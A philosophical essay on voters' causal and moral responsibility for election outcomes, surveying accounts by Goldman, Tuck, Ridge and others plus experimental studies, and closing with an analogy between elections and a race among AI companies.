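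Another reply is that being a cause has value apart from the value of the result. Brennan and Sayre-McCord find the wish to be a cause familiar. People want to be the ones who please their partners, and researchers want their own papers to contribute to progress in their field. But the seventh guard can be a cause of a rescue in either boat. The large boat is the better choice only if the extra value of being a cause of the larger rescue exceeds the value of a stranger's life, and a guard who thought it did would be alarmingly vain. If the extra value is less than that, the guard takes the small boat, which is the right answer.

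The reply therefore handles the coast guard case as long as the value is small, and a small value may still cover $15 worth of a voter's time. It also avoids Chappell's argument, which assumes that the value grows with the importance of the result. Someone might enjoy having helped to save the world and think the pleasure worth a lollipop. But this makes the reason to vote depend on personal taste. Such a reason also fits easily into the calculus of voting, as Goldman conceded. Brennan and Sayre-McCord point out that a person who wants to be a cause of a win is very unlikely to become one without voting, so the person's own vote is very likely to be pivotal in fulfilling that wish.

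But the accounts may be about whom to praise and blame rather than what to do. If all seven guards go to the ship, the 140 survivors can thank all seven, even if one of them should have gone elsewhere. This reading removes the conflict with the coast guard case, but it also means giving up Goldman's claim that the prospect of credit is a reason to vote.

Goldman could try to keep that claim by arguing that the seventh guard deserves no credit for ignoring the lone sailor and joining a crew that already had enough people. This is plausible, but it requires deciding what the guard should have done before deciding who gets credit, so the prospect of credit can't be what makes the small boat the right choice.

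Ridge mentions a related worry, that there is something narcissistic about voting in order to be praiseworthy, just as there is about being kind in order to be admirable, but doesn't think it is decisive. Some philosophers hold that being wrong is the same thing as deserving blame, and wanting to avoid wrongdoing is a respectable motive. A voter might also want to avoid complicity with evil. Neither motive gives the seventh guard a reason to join the large boat, because the job needs only six guards and leaving it to the other six doesn't make the seventh complicit in anything.

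*On the Moral Duties of Voters* (2024) offers a more collective defence. Drawing on Goldman and Parfit, it argues that considering only the impact of one's own vote is a moral mistake. Voting is something citizens do together, so they should ask what their votes will do in aggregate. This approach gives the right answer about the coast guards, because the best thing the seven can do together is to send one of them to the small boat. But the best thing a candidate's supporters can do together may likewise be to let one of them leave town. Thinking as a group gives each person a reason to do their part in the best plan, which may not need another vote.

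Brennan and Sayre-McCord admit that their examples may not be decisive, because Goldman's and Tuck's approach might lead to better results than the calculus of voting in other cases, and because good results may not be all that matters morally. They suspect that the approach belongs in an account of what makes a virtuous voter, but a virtuous coast guard would still take the small boat.

### A tiny chance of a large benefit

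Parfit later gave up the appeal to what people do together. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he wrote that the supposed mistake in moral mathematics had been his own and that "we never need to appeal to these effects". He had already defended voting in another way in a letter published as *Correspondence* (1981), which replied to two essays claiming that people who try to do the most good should ignore very tiny chances. Parfit argued that such chances can affect what these people should do, and gave the example of voting for the better candidate in an American presidential election.

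This defence keeps Downs's assumption that a vote matters only if it is pivotal, but it counts the benefit to everyone. Mladenović and Vasić give a version from a 2007 paper by Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan, on which a citizen should vote if

*h*(*B* + α*Ns*) > *C*

Here *B* is the benefit to the voter, *N* is the number of other people affected, *s* is the average benefit to each of them, and α is the weight the voter gives a stranger's benefit relative to their own. As the electorate grows, *h* gets smaller but *N* gets larger. If *h* is about 1 in *N*, these changes cancel out, and voting in a large country is worthwhile if α*s* is greater than the cost of voting. *Casting the Decisive Vote* also gives roughly 1 in *N* as the chance at which a vote's benefit to the community justifies casting it.

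Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, considers a voter who cares about everyone equally, so that α is 1. A pivotal vote either breaks a tie or creates one, and if a coin toss settles ties, it is worth only half the difference between winning and losing. The condition for voting becomes

½ × *h* × *N* × *s* > *C*

This holds whenever *h* is at least 1 in *N* and the average benefit is more than twice the cost of voting.

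To show that *h* is often that large, Barnett uses an argument much like Toby Ord's, but also assumes that at least half of all upsets are by less than ten percentage points. Suppose there are a million other voters and the underdog has a 10 per cent chance of winning. The favourite then has at least a 5 per cent chance of getting between 45 and 50 per cent of the vote. If a tie is at least as likely as any other total in that range, its chance is at least 1 in a million. The assumption about upsets looks safe, since Barnett found 12 upsets in United States Senate races between 2010 and 2018, and 11 of them were by no more than ten points.

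Barnett applies the argument to an example that Jason Brennan used to argue that voting is futile. In the example, a candidate's victory is worth $33 billion to the public, and each of 122,293,322 voters has a 50.5 per cent chance of supporting that candidate. On the weighted-coin model, the expected benefit of one more vote is $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. But on that model an upset is almost impossible, even in a race this close. If *h* is instead 1 in 122,293,322, the expected benefit is half of $33 billion divided by the number of voters, or $134.92, which is easily enough to justify spending $15 worth of time.

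Some objections concern the estimate of *h*. In *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, Liron and Enoch (2023) agree that Barnett has shown that the usual pessimism is too hasty, but they doubt that a tie is always at least as likely as a clearer upset. Suppose the polls put a candidate at 52 per cent but may have missed a group of voters, in which case the real figure is about 48. A result near 50 is then unlikely either way. A terrorist attack just before the election or a guru who tells 4 per cent of voters to switch sides could have a similar effect.

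Barnett answered in correspondence that voters rarely know about such gaps in the likely results. This seems a good reply for most elections, because if a voter has no idea whether the polls are off by two, three or four points, the possibilities taken together largely fill the gap. Liron and Enoch respond, tentatively, that this uncertainty differs in kind from uncertainty about whether one's vote will be pivotal, and that voters sometimes know enough about their own election to expect a gap.

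Safe states are a bigger problem for Barnett's argument. *Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020) notes that upsets in some states are much less likely than in his examples. Fullhart uses New Jersey in 2020, where *The Economist* gave Joe Biden well over a 99 per cent chance of winning. Barnett's minimum shrinks in proportion to the underdog's chance. If that chance were 1 per cent in the $33 billion election, the guaranteed benefit would fall from $134.92 to $13.49, less than the $15 cost of voting. The true benefit could be higher, but the argument would no longer prove that voting is worthwhile.

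Voters may also pick the wrong candidate. Liron and Enoch, citing Jason Brennan and Freiman, note that a vote has less expected value the less certain it is to be for the better side. Someone who is 60 per cent sure should subtract a 40 per cent chance of doing harm from a 60 per cent chance of doing good, which reduces $134.92 to about $27. Being 55 per cent sure reduces it to about $13. *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020) makes the related complaint that effective altruists, who try to use evidence to find out how to do the most good, measure the effects of charities carefully but often make up a figure for how much better one candidate is than another. Ridge argues that voters' costs rise if they study the question properly. Ten hours of study at $15 an hour would cost $150.

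Ridge also thinks that citizens may legitimately ignore such small chances, because people could never decide anything if they had to consider every remote possibility. Barnett responds with an example from Parfit. Suppose that each component of a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. If engineers ignored all such chances, a catastrophe would soon become likely, because there are so many components, reactors and days. Ridge is right that nobody can calculate everything, but elections happen only every few years, and thinking about each one once doesn't take much effort.

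The expected-value argument gives the right answers in the cases that trouble Goldman and Tuck. The seventh guard should take the small boat unless the large one is likely enough to need a spare, and nobody should cast the 51st vote in the demon's referendum. The argument can also justify voting in a close race, but not voting for a candidate who is certain to win, which was the vote Goldman and Tuck most wanted to defend.

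Fullhart tries to fill this gap with evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best evidence of a good result, even if the act doesn't cause it. People with similar backgrounds tend to vote alike, so one person's decision to vote in New Jersey is some evidence that similar people in states with closer races will vote too. The theory is controversial. Fullhart accepts its odd implication that someone who has always voted for the loser might have to vote for the worse candidate, because doing so would be evidence that the better one will win.

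### Whether responsibility brings people to the polls

Goldman and Tuck also hope to explain why so many people vote, and their explanation could be right even if their advice is wrong. Brennan and Sayre-McCord agree that the wish to be a cause can lead people to vote, but they doubt that this wish has anything to do with minimally sufficient sets. Voters may just recognise that they can't claim any credit for a victory if they stay at home.

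If people thought about their votes in terms of *g*, then besides turning out, they should also put significant effort into learning about the candidates, contrary to what Downs predicted. Self-interest should guide their votes nearly as much as it guides their shopping. Goldman and Tuck could still explain ignorant voters, but only by adding that these voters wrongly think they know enough.

Brennan and Sayre-McCord use the dean who enjoys making changes to explain why a stronger sense of responsibility might discourage people from voting. After reading Goldman or Tuck, the dean feels more accountable for the results, so may hesitate if there is a serious chance that the changes will make things worse. Voters have a similar reason to hesitate. Many citizens support the other candidate, often because they sincerely think that candidate is morally better, and this should make each side a little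 less confident in its choice.

The effect on a citizen depends on how confident they remain. Suppose, as before, that guilt over helping to elect the worse candidate weighs twice as much as satisfaction over helping to elect the better one, and set aside any blame for abstaining. The two balance when a citizen is two-thirds sure they have picked the better candidate. A greater sense of responsibility magnifies both, so people who are more than two-thirds sure have a stronger reason to vote, and people who are less sure have a stronger reason to stay at home. Total turnout could rise or fall, depending on how many people are in each group. Brennan and Sayre-McCord offer no data on this and call it an open question at best.

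Some unsure citizens may learn more instead of staying at home. Brennan and Sayre-McCord agree that a greater sense of responsibility would encourage this among people who already intend to vote, but learning takes time, and others may find it easier to abstain. If those who abstain would have voted for the worse candidate, their absence presumably does some good, but how much depends on the chance, *h*, that their votes would have changed the result.

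## What each voter is responsible for, and how much

Goldman's and Tuck's accounts are more convincing about blame than about what to do on election day. Brennan and Sayre-McCord describe the case that most favours these accounts. Someone who voted for Hitler in the German election of July 1932 says in defence that Hitler would have done just as well without that one vote. This is almost certainly true, but hardly anyone would accept it as an excuse. Brennan and Sayre-McCord think such a voter deserves some contempt and ought to feel guilty.

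A causal account can explain why, since the voter helped to cause Hitler's success, though somewhat indirectly. The Nazi Party came first in July 1932 with about 37 per cent of the vote, but it didn't win a majority, and Hitler became chancellor only the following January, when President Hindenburg appointed him. The votes gave the party its seats, but what resulted from those seats also depended on other people.

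### Attitude, agency and risk

Brennan and Sayre-McCord agree that everyone who votes for a winner is in some important sense responsible for the win. They doubt that this responsibility has to rest on a theory of causes. People often say they take responsibility for something they are sure they didn't cause, as a minister might after an official's mistake, but nobody talks about "accepting causation" in that way.

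On their view, a person who votes for a bad candidate is to blame for several things, whoever wins. One is the attitude the vote reveals. Someone who admires Hitler's eugenics policies deserves contempt for that, even if the admiration never leads to anything. Expressing such an attitude is worse than only holding it, since the person could have kept quiet. The voter has also put their own agency behind the candidate and risked helping a terrible candidate win.

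People exercise agency, in the everyday sense used here, when they play tennis but not when they choose to do nothing. Abstaining is also a choice, but a passive one. Brennan and Sayre-McCord think that a vote puts a person's agency behind a candidate only because it has some chance of affecting the result, but they deny that the moral weight of doing so grows in proportion to that chance.

A voter can be guilty of some of these things and not others. A person who votes for a racist candidate only to win a bet takes the same risk as a sincere supporter but doesn't share the supporter's attitude. A sincere supporter who stays at home has the attitude but hasn't acted on it.

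Expression is probably the most doubtful item on the list. Ridge points out that people usually vote in private, so a vote may express an opinion only as cheering for a team alone at home does. Ridge also quotes an objection from Tuck, who thinks voting can express loyalty to a community only because people believe votes help choose a candidate. Brennan and Sayre-McCord can accept much of this, since they think a ballot is a distinctive way to express an opinion because it may have effects.

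The risk is easier to measure. Barnett estimates that a vote for the better candidate in the $33 billion election had an expected benefit of about $135, so a vote for the worse one had an expected cost of the same amount. In a predictable landslide, the expected cost would be close to zero. But a racist candidate's supporters in a safe state don't seem much less blameworthy than supporters in a swing state. If that is right, their attitudes and agency must account for most of the blame.

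### Bad candidates who lose

Suppose that in each of two neighbouring towns, a candidate for mayor promises to drive out a minority. Carla votes for one of them, who wins by 2,000 votes. Dev votes for the other, who loses by 2,000. Carla and Dev have the same motives, and their candidates had the same chance of winning.

On Goldman's account, Carla helped cause a bad result and Dev did not. Tuck would say the same if Carla's ballot was in the set that settled the election. Brennan and Sayre-McCord hold both voters responsible for their attitudes, for expressing them, for putting their agency behind a bad cause and for the risk they took. Goldman and Tuck needn't disagree, since neither claims that causal responsibility is the only kind a voter can have. But if Dev is already about as blameworthy as Carla, it is less clear how much Carla's causal responsibility adds.

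Brennan and Sayre-McCord still think the result matters. They are inclined to say that people who put their agency behind a result are responsible for it if it comes about, whether or not they helped cause it. On this view, Carla is responsible for something that Dev is not. Their disagreement with Goldman and Tuck is therefore narrower than it first seems. It is about whether a voter has to be a cause of the result to be responsible for it.

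Someone whose postal vote was lost before any clerk saw it supported the winning candidate as fully as anyone else, and the vote had a chance of affecting the result. By Brennan and Sayre-McCord's reasoning, this person seems to be responsible for the candidate's win, which is hard to believe. Whether a vote helped cause the result does seem to affect what the voter is responsible for, even if it has little bearing on how badly the voter behaved.

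This leaves a difference between Carla and Dev that is entirely due to luck. Ridge accepts that it can seem unjust to blame people differently when they were equally ill-willed, but replies that this is a problem for almost everyone. Both the law and ordinary morality treat murder as worse than attempted murder.

Ridge suggests reducing the problem by considering a voter's expected culpability. Before the election, a careful voter estimates how much blame each option could bring and how likely it is to do so, then picks the option with the lowest expected blame. If things turn out badly anyway, having taken this care is an excuse. The proposal protects conscientious voters from bad luck but requires more work from them. It doesn't help Carla, who has no such excuse and is still worse off than Dev.

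*A New Form of Moral Luck?* (Sartorio 2015) discusses a more puzzling kind of luck, in which a person's responsibility seems to depend only on whether other responsible people are present and what they contribute. The case of the abstainers and the blizzard was an example. Any rule that divides responsibility among voters adds more of this luck, because each person's share then depends on how many others there are.

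### Whole responsibility or a share

Goldman leaves open how contributors should divide the credit. Tuck comes closer to an answer in a passage that Brennan and Sayre-McCord quote. He says that if a result is worth 200 units of benefit, each vote in the set that settled the election "represents" all 200. He adds that the vote doesn't have that value itself, because a representative differs from what it represents. If it did, five votes that secured the result would be worth 1,000 units between them. This distinction avoids counting the benefit five times, but it doesn't determine how much credit each voter should get.

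According to a principle Ridge calls Indivisible, each member of a group that brings about a result together is fully responsible for it, other things being equal. According to the alternative, Divisible, each member is only partly responsible. People who accept Divisible will probably also accept Proportional, which makes each person's responsibility proportional to their contribution. Someone who gives money to a campaign and persuades friends to vote would then bear more responsibility than someone who only votes.

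To show why the choice matters, Ridge returns to the candidates Horrible, Acceptable and Great, and supposes that everyone votes. Horrible gets 10 million votes, Acceptable 9 million and Great 2 million. Horrible's supporters deliberately elected Horrible, while the other voters only failed to prevent it. That failure is usually less serious, just as a bystander who could have stopped a murder at some risk is less guilty than the murderer.

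Under Indivisible, everyone who supported Great or Acceptable is fully responsible for failing to stop Horrible. Many people would say that Great's supporters are more to blame, because they threw their votes away on someone who couldn't win. But the two groups had 11 million votes between them, and either candidate would have won if the other's supporters had all switched.

Divisible and Proportional do produce a difference. Great's 2 million supporters share the responsibility for not electing Acceptable, so each bears one two-millionth of it, while each of Acceptable's 9 million supporters bears one nine-millionth of the responsibility for not electing Great. A supporter of Great is therefore 4.5 times as culpable as a supporter of Acceptable. Dividing instead by the number of voters who needed to switch, just over 1 million of Great's supporters or just over 8 million of Acceptable's,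 gives a ratio of about eight. Ridge prefers to divide by the whole group but reports that Great's supporters are "about eight or nine times more culpable", which fits only the second method.

Now suppose that another 14 million people abstained. Acceptable failed to win because 16 million people voted for neither Horrible nor Acceptable, and Great failed to win because 23 million people voted for neither Horrible nor Great. Ridge thinks it would be arbitrary to blame only some of the people in either group. Abstainers belong to both groups, so they bear a share of the blame for each failure.

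| | Share of not electing Acceptable | Share of not electing Great | Combined, in billionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voted for Great** | 1 in 16 million | None | 62.5 |
| **Voted for Acceptable** | None | 1 in 23 million | 43.5 |
| **Abstained** | 1 in 16 million | 1 in 23 million | 106 |

If the two failures are equally serious, as in the last column, an abstainer is 1.7 times as culpable as a supporter of Great and 2.4 times as culpable as a supporter of Acceptable. Ridge welcomes the conclusion that abstainers are the most culpable, because many people think abstainers neglect a civic duty.

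The other changes are less welcome. Supporters of Great are now only 1.4 times as culpable as supporters of Acceptable, so the complaint about wasted votes is much weaker. Each supporter of Great also bears an eighth of the blame they bore before, although they did the same thing and the only difference is that 14 million other people stayed at home.

Small groups raise a similar difficulty. Suppose again that nobody abstains, but Great has only 900,000 supporters. They couldn't have elected Acceptable by switching, so by this reasoning none of them is to blame for failing to do so. If there were 1,000,001 supporters, all of them would have had to switch for Acceptable to win, and each would bear about a millionth of the blame. A supporter's share jumps from nothing to its maximum when the group becomes just large enough, then falls as more people join.

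Ridge defends the use of whole groups with the case of a heavy object that is slowly crushing someone on a beach. The people trying to lift it need ten more helpers, but several hundred sunbathers nearby ignore their pleas. It would be absurd to single out ten of the sunbathers for blame. But the case gives less support to dividing the blame. If the blame were divided, each of 300 sunbathers would bear a thirtieth of what each of ten would bear, and most people would probably not think the extra sunbathers made each one's behaviour so much less bad.

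### The incentive to recruit accomplices

Dividing responsibility also rewards some wrongdoers for acting with others. Suppose a robbery deserves ten years in prison and the robbers divide the sentence equally. A robber with nine accomplices would serve one year instead of ten. Ridge thinks this helps explain why law and common sense often reject division for deliberate wrongs. For example, people who plot a murder and shoot the victim together are each guilty of the whole murder.

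English courts once distinguished between accomplices. A getaway driver could plead duress as a defence to murder, but the person who fired the gun could not. The courts later gave up this distinction. In *Abbott v The Queen*, they refused the defence to a man who had held the victim down while someone else stabbed her.

Responsibility is more often divided when nobody meant to do wrong. Ridge notes that the law sometimes apportions strict liability, which a person can bear without having been at fault. People also divide praise. They say that no one player deserves all the credit for a team's win, and they admire a large donor to a charity more than someone who gives pennies. Dividing praise may even do some good by encouraging people to compete for it.

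Ridge infers that Divisible and Proportional are plausible for most voters, who don't believe they are doing anything wrong and are at worst negligent. He acknowledges that the worry about accomplices is practical, and that the usefulness of blaming someone is the wrong kind of reason for deciding whether they are blameworthy. But he thinks practical considerations may help determine the general rules about responsibility, though not how those rules apply to a particular person.

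If Ridge is right, someone who voted for Hitler in July 1932 because of the persecution he promised can't easily claim only a share of the blame, because the wrong was deliberate. A careless voter who hadn't paid attention could more plausibly claim a small share, but even that can be substantial. If the wrong result costs the public $33 billion and five million people voted for it, each is responsible for $6,600 of harm, while the voter's original excuse would have made each responsible for none of it.

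### Whether causation comes in degrees

Proportional assumes that causal contributions have sizes. Sartorio argues in *More of a Cause?* (2019) that they do not, and that the appearance of degrees is an illusion. *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, a short summary of the argument, gives the example of a dish made mostly of black beans, though other beans would have done just as well. The dish also contains a little cilantro, which no other herb could replace. The beans come closer to being sufficient for the dish, while the cilantro comes closer to being necessary. Sartorio sees no principled way to decide which contributed more, and concludes that the question makes no sense.

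Voting rules can create the same conflict. Suppose all five members of a committee vote for a motion. If the motion needed five votes, each vote was necessary but far from sufficient. If it needed only one, each vote was sufficient but not necessary. So each member contributed more under the first rule by the standard of necessity, but more under the second by the standard of sufficiency.

Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that degrees of causation can be useful even if there is more than one way to measure them. They also cite psychological evidence that people think in degrees. In one set of experiments about businesses that dumped waste, some participants were completely confident that a business was a weak cause, so a low rating need not mean that the person is unsure whether something was a cause at all.

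Illari and her co-authors nevertheless agree with Sartorio that degrees of causation can't determine degrees of moral responsibility. This matters more for donors and campaigners than for ordinary voters. In an ordinary election, every vote for the winner is equally close to being necessary and equally close to being sufficient, so Ridge can give voters equal shares without settling the dispute. Anyone who wants to compare a voter with a donor, or a vote in a close race with a vote in a landslide, needs a further standard.

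### The distance from a pivotal vote

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed such a standard in 2004. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the idea that a vote can be a cause of a result if it would have been pivotal had some other people voted differently. They then count how many of those other votes would have to change. If *k* is the smallest number that would make a vote pivotal, the voter's degree of responsibility is

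1/(*k* + 1)

If a vote is already pivotal, no other votes have to change, so the voter's degree of responsibility is 1. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five others would have to switch before a given voter's vote became pivotal, so each voter's degree is 1/6. At 1,001 to 0, it is 1/501. People who voted for the loser have a degree of 0 because their votes did not cause the win.

In the library committee's six-to-three vote for closure, A's vote would have been pivotal if one other supporter had voted against it. A and each of the other supporters therefore have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The table compares this with equal shares and with undivided responsibility.

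| Vote | Equal shares | Chockler and Halpern | Undivided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, 5 to 4 | 1/5 | 1 | 1 |
| Committee, 6 to 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Committee, 9 to 0 | 1/9 | 1/5 | 1 |
| Election, 5 million to 4 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 500,000 | 1 |

Only the equal shares add up to one. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, the six supporters of closure have a total responsibility of three, and in a five-to-four vote the five supporters have a total of five. The measure depends on the margin, not the size of the winning side. If a candidate won by 50 million votes to 49 million, each supporter's degree of responsibility would still be 1 in 500,000, while an equal share would fall to 1 in 50 million.

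On this measure, F's support halves the other five supporters' responsibility. That is an improvement on the counterfactual test, under which F's support removes it entirely, but someone who thinks A did exactly the same thing in both votes may still wonder why F's decision should affect A's responsibility so much.

A voter's degree of responsibility also depends on which changes to the votes are allowed. Lagnado and Gerstenberg, in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, assume that voters can support their candidate or stay at home, but cannot switch sides. In the five-million-to-four-million election, 999,999 of the winner's other supporters would then have to stay at home before a supporter's vote became pivotal. Each supporter's degree of responsibility would be 1 in a million, half the figure in the table.

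Halpern gives a more awkward example in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014). One voter controls eight votes, another controls fewer, and both support the winner. If the larger voter has to cast all eight votes the same way, the smaller voter can never affect the result and so has no responsibility for it. But if the larger voter may split them four to four, that one change would make the smaller voter pivotal, and the smaller voter's degree of responsibility becomes 1/2. It would still be 1/2 if the smaller voter had one vote and the larger had 1,000, because the measure counts how many voters would have to act differently, not how much each would have to change.

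Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person could expect to have, given what they knew before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If a supporter of closure expected the vote to be either five to four or six to three, with equal probability, their degree of blame would be the average of 1 and 1/2, or 3/4.

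Chockler and Halpern do not intend even this to measure moral responsibility. They deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, which they think moral judgements require. They say President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that deciding whether he acted wrongly would mean considering what else he could have done.

The two kinds of judgement can be far apart in a real election. In 2012, Robert McDonald and Olivia Ballou tied for a seat on the council of Walton, Kentucky, with 669 votes each. Ten minutes before the polls closed, McDonald's wife, Katie, had told him by phone that she hadn't voted, and he had told her not to bother because he didn't think one vote would matter. Lagnado and Gerstenberg give her failure to vote the highest possible degree of causal responsibility, because he would have won if she had voted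 for him. If Ballou had won by two votes, the degree would have been 1/2.

But McDonald didn't blame his wife, who worked nights, was training as a nurse and had three children. Lagnado and Gerstenberg add that she would have been more to blame if she had missed the vote to meet a lover, though her causal responsibility would have been the same.

### How people judge votes in small committees

In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum (2015) studied how people assign partial credit and blame. They recruited 208 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to read about committees of three or five members voting on a policy. Participants learned each member's party, which party supported the policy, how many votes the policy needed to pass and how everyone had voted.

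The researchers started with 5,312 possible combinations. They merged those that differed only in which of several similar members cast a vote, and removed those in which most of the committee voted against what their party affiliation suggested. This left 170 combinations, and each participant saw 17 of them. For each one, participants rated how responsible one or two members were for the result, from 0 to 100. They rated only members who had voted for the outcome that occurred.

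In one example, a policy that the Democrats supported needed two votes out of three. One Democrat voted for it, but another Democrat, Ryan, and a Republican, Dallas, voted against it, so it failed. Either of them could have saved the policy, so they are equally responsible on Chockler and Halpern's measure. But participants held Ryan more responsible, presumably because they expected a Democrat to support the policy.

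As the measure predicts, ratings were higher for members whose votes were closer to being pivotal, but the ratings changed less than the measure does. In the researchers' full statistical model, moving from a degree of 1/2 to a degree of 1 added only about eight points. Voting differently from everyone else mattered more. The predicted rating for a lone voter on a committee of five is about 22 points higher than for a member of a unanimous committee whose vote is equally close to being pivotal.

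The full model also includes whether members voted with their party, how much their votes were likely to matter beforehand and whether the policy passed. It accounts for 62 per cent of the variation in the average ratings, and its predictions correlate with them at 0.79. A model with only closeness to being pivotal and how much the vote was likely to matter beforehand accounts for 33 per cent.

*Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, a later paper from Gerstenberg's group by Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues, reports three experiments. One has the same 208 participants and 170 votes as the earlier work, so it is a new analysis of that data, not a second test. The new model predicts responsibility ratings from how surprising a vote was, how close it was to being pivotal and how many members voted for the outcome. Each additional contributor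 lowers a member's rating by about 5.5 points. The model's predictions have a correlation of 0.77 with the average ratings, or 0.76 if surprise is left out.

Ordinary judgement thus seems to combine Chockler and Halpern's idea with something like Ridge's Divisible. People hold a member less responsible when the member's vote was further from being pivotal, and also when more members contributed. But they don't divide responsibility equally. In the model, going from one contributor to five lowers a member's rating by about 22 points out of 100, whereas equal division would lower it by four-fifths.

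In another of the experiments, 40 people rated how important and how surprising individual votes were. When all five members supported a policy, participants considered a member's vote more important if the policy had needed all five votes than if it had needed only one. That favours necessity over sufficiency. But they rated a lone supporter's vote about 22 points higher still when it was enough to pass a policy. That vote was both necessary and sufficient, so people may care about both standards, which Sartorio thinks nobody can combine in a principled way.

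The remaining experiment tested whether morality changes the pattern. The analysis included only the 236 participants who passed both check questions. Some read about a committee that voted to put all government documents in Arial. Others read about one that voted to bring back corporal punishment in schools, and rated either how responsible members were for the result or how wrong it was to vote for it.

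| | Average rating | Effect of closeness to being pivotal | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsibility for the font** | 66 | 38 | 23 to 54 |
| **Responsibility for corporal punishment** | 78 | 9 | −6 to 23 |
| **Wrongness of voting for corporal punishment** | 89 | 0 | −4 to 4 |

The effect is the estimated difference in rating between a vote with a degree of 0 and one with a degree of 1. It was large for the font, much smaller for corporal punishment and absent for wrongness. Langenhoff and colleagues regard closeness to being pivotal as a good predictor of responsibility for corporal punishment, but the interval includes zero, so the evidence is weak. Each additional contributor did lower those ratings slightly, by about four points.

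These findings fit Brennan and Sayre-McCord's account quite well. People seem to judge whether a vote was wrong by what the voter supported, regardless of how everyone else voted, but other people's votes somewhat affect their judgments of responsibility for the result. The voter of July 1932 who says that one vote changed nothing would probably do little to persuade participants like these.

Extending the numbers to a national election is much harder. The model that subtracts 5.5 points for each contributor works for committees of up to five, but with 20 contributors it would give even a pivotal and very surprising vote a rating below zero. People's ratings must level off somewhere, and the experiments cannot show where. People might see little difference between a ten-thousandth and a ten-millionth of the responsibility, or they might stop thinking in shares altogether when the group is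 a whole electorate.

The committees also lacked much of what makes elections difficult to judge, including abstention and secret ballots. Every member voted, and participants knew how each one had voted. Participants rated only people on the winning side, so none of these experiments shows whether they would have judged Dev less harshly than Carla.

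## How an AI race resembles an election and how it differs

Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, so their number is closer to that of the library committee than to that of a national electorate. In an AI race, these companies compete to build more capable AI sooner, and each may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Several other industry leaders soon voiced support. One obstacle is that every company in the race can give an excuse much like the voter's: if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

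Goldman and Tuck developed their accounts for elections and other joint projects. To apply these accounts to AI companies, we have to reason from their definitions, which is easiest with invented cases.

### The parts of the comparison

The AI race's equivalent of a bad candidate winning is a catastrophe caused by AI, such as people losing control of a system that then does enormous harm. The votes for it are work that makes AI more capable, like a better training method or a larger training run. The threshold is the level of capability that is enough for a catastrophe, given the precautions in place. A company abstains if it does no such work, whether it never entered the race or left it. The closest thing to an opposing vote is work that raises the threshold, such as research on keeping AI systems under control.

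A company can do both kinds of work at once, whereas a voter has to pick a side. Goldman's tug of war can accommodate this because only the net pull matters. Fudenberg and Koh's model is partly similar. It has two companies and a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate, with a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced company's capability exceeds the threshold. But the companies' efforts don't add up like pulls on a rope, because the risk depends only on the more advanced company.

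Individual researchers are like voters in a smaller election inside a company. Goldman divides an American presidential election into two steps, and an AI race could be divided the same way. Researchers help their company build a system, and that system may then help cause a catastrophe.

A bad candidate's supporters want the candidate to win, while AI companies presumably don't want a catastrophe. This difference affects blame but not causation, just as the voter misled by a misprinted ballot paper still contributes to the result.

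### Seven companies and a shared pool

Suppose that seven companies of equal size each add one unit of research to a shared pool, and that five units are enough to produce a catastrophe. These numbers match Wright's example of seven polluters, so the same conclusions apply. No company caused the catastrophe by the counterfactual test, but all seven did on Goldman's account.

On Tuck's account, which companies caused a catastrophe depends on the order in which they contributed. If a different company contributes each month from January to July and the catastrophe happens in May, only the first five are causes. Goldman would probably have to agree, because research has no counterpart to the election rules that let him ignore the order of votes.

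The two accounts differ if the catastrophe happens in December, when all seven units are in the pool. Tuck might still pick out the first five contributions, since they reached the threshold. But if the dangerous system draws on all seven units, Goldman's answer is better, because the order in which the units arrived seems no more important than the order in which clerks count ballots.

Pooling also affects how fast companies want to go. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models an industry in which every company publishes its findings immediately, so all of them work from the same frontier. No company can get ahead, and each one's research adds to a danger it fully shares. In the model, the companies therefore slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan notes that real companies fall short of this ideal because they publish late and keep some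 research private.

### One company finishes first

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, do not share their research. Alder builds a dangerous system in month 24, and a catastrophe follows immediately. Birch would have built an equally dangerous system in month 25, and Cedar in month 27.

This is a case of pre-emption, like that of a gunman who shoots someone about to drink poisoned tea. A catastrophe would have happened even without Alder, so none of the companies counts as a cause under the counterfactual test. But Alder clearly caused the catastrophe that did happen. Goldman and Tuck can both accept this, because Alder's work was enough by itself and neither Birch nor Cedar had finished a system.

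The rivals may still have contributed by putting pressure on Alder. Suppose Alder skipped two months of testing only because Birch was a month behind. If Alder had run the tests, it would have found and repaired the fault and warned Cedar, which would have made the same repair before finishing in month 27. Without Birch there would have been no catastrophe, so Birch's competition passes the counterfactual test even though Birch never finished. Alder could have run the tests anyway, which is a good reason to blame Alder more than Birch, but it doesn't show that Birch had no effect.

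If competition from either Birch or Cedar alone would have been enough to make Alder skip the tests, the pressure is overdetermined. Alder would still have skipped them if one rival had been absent, but not if both had been. Goldman's rule, extended from votes to competitive pressure, would count both rivals as causes. His account can therefore be useful even when one company builds the dangerous system alone.

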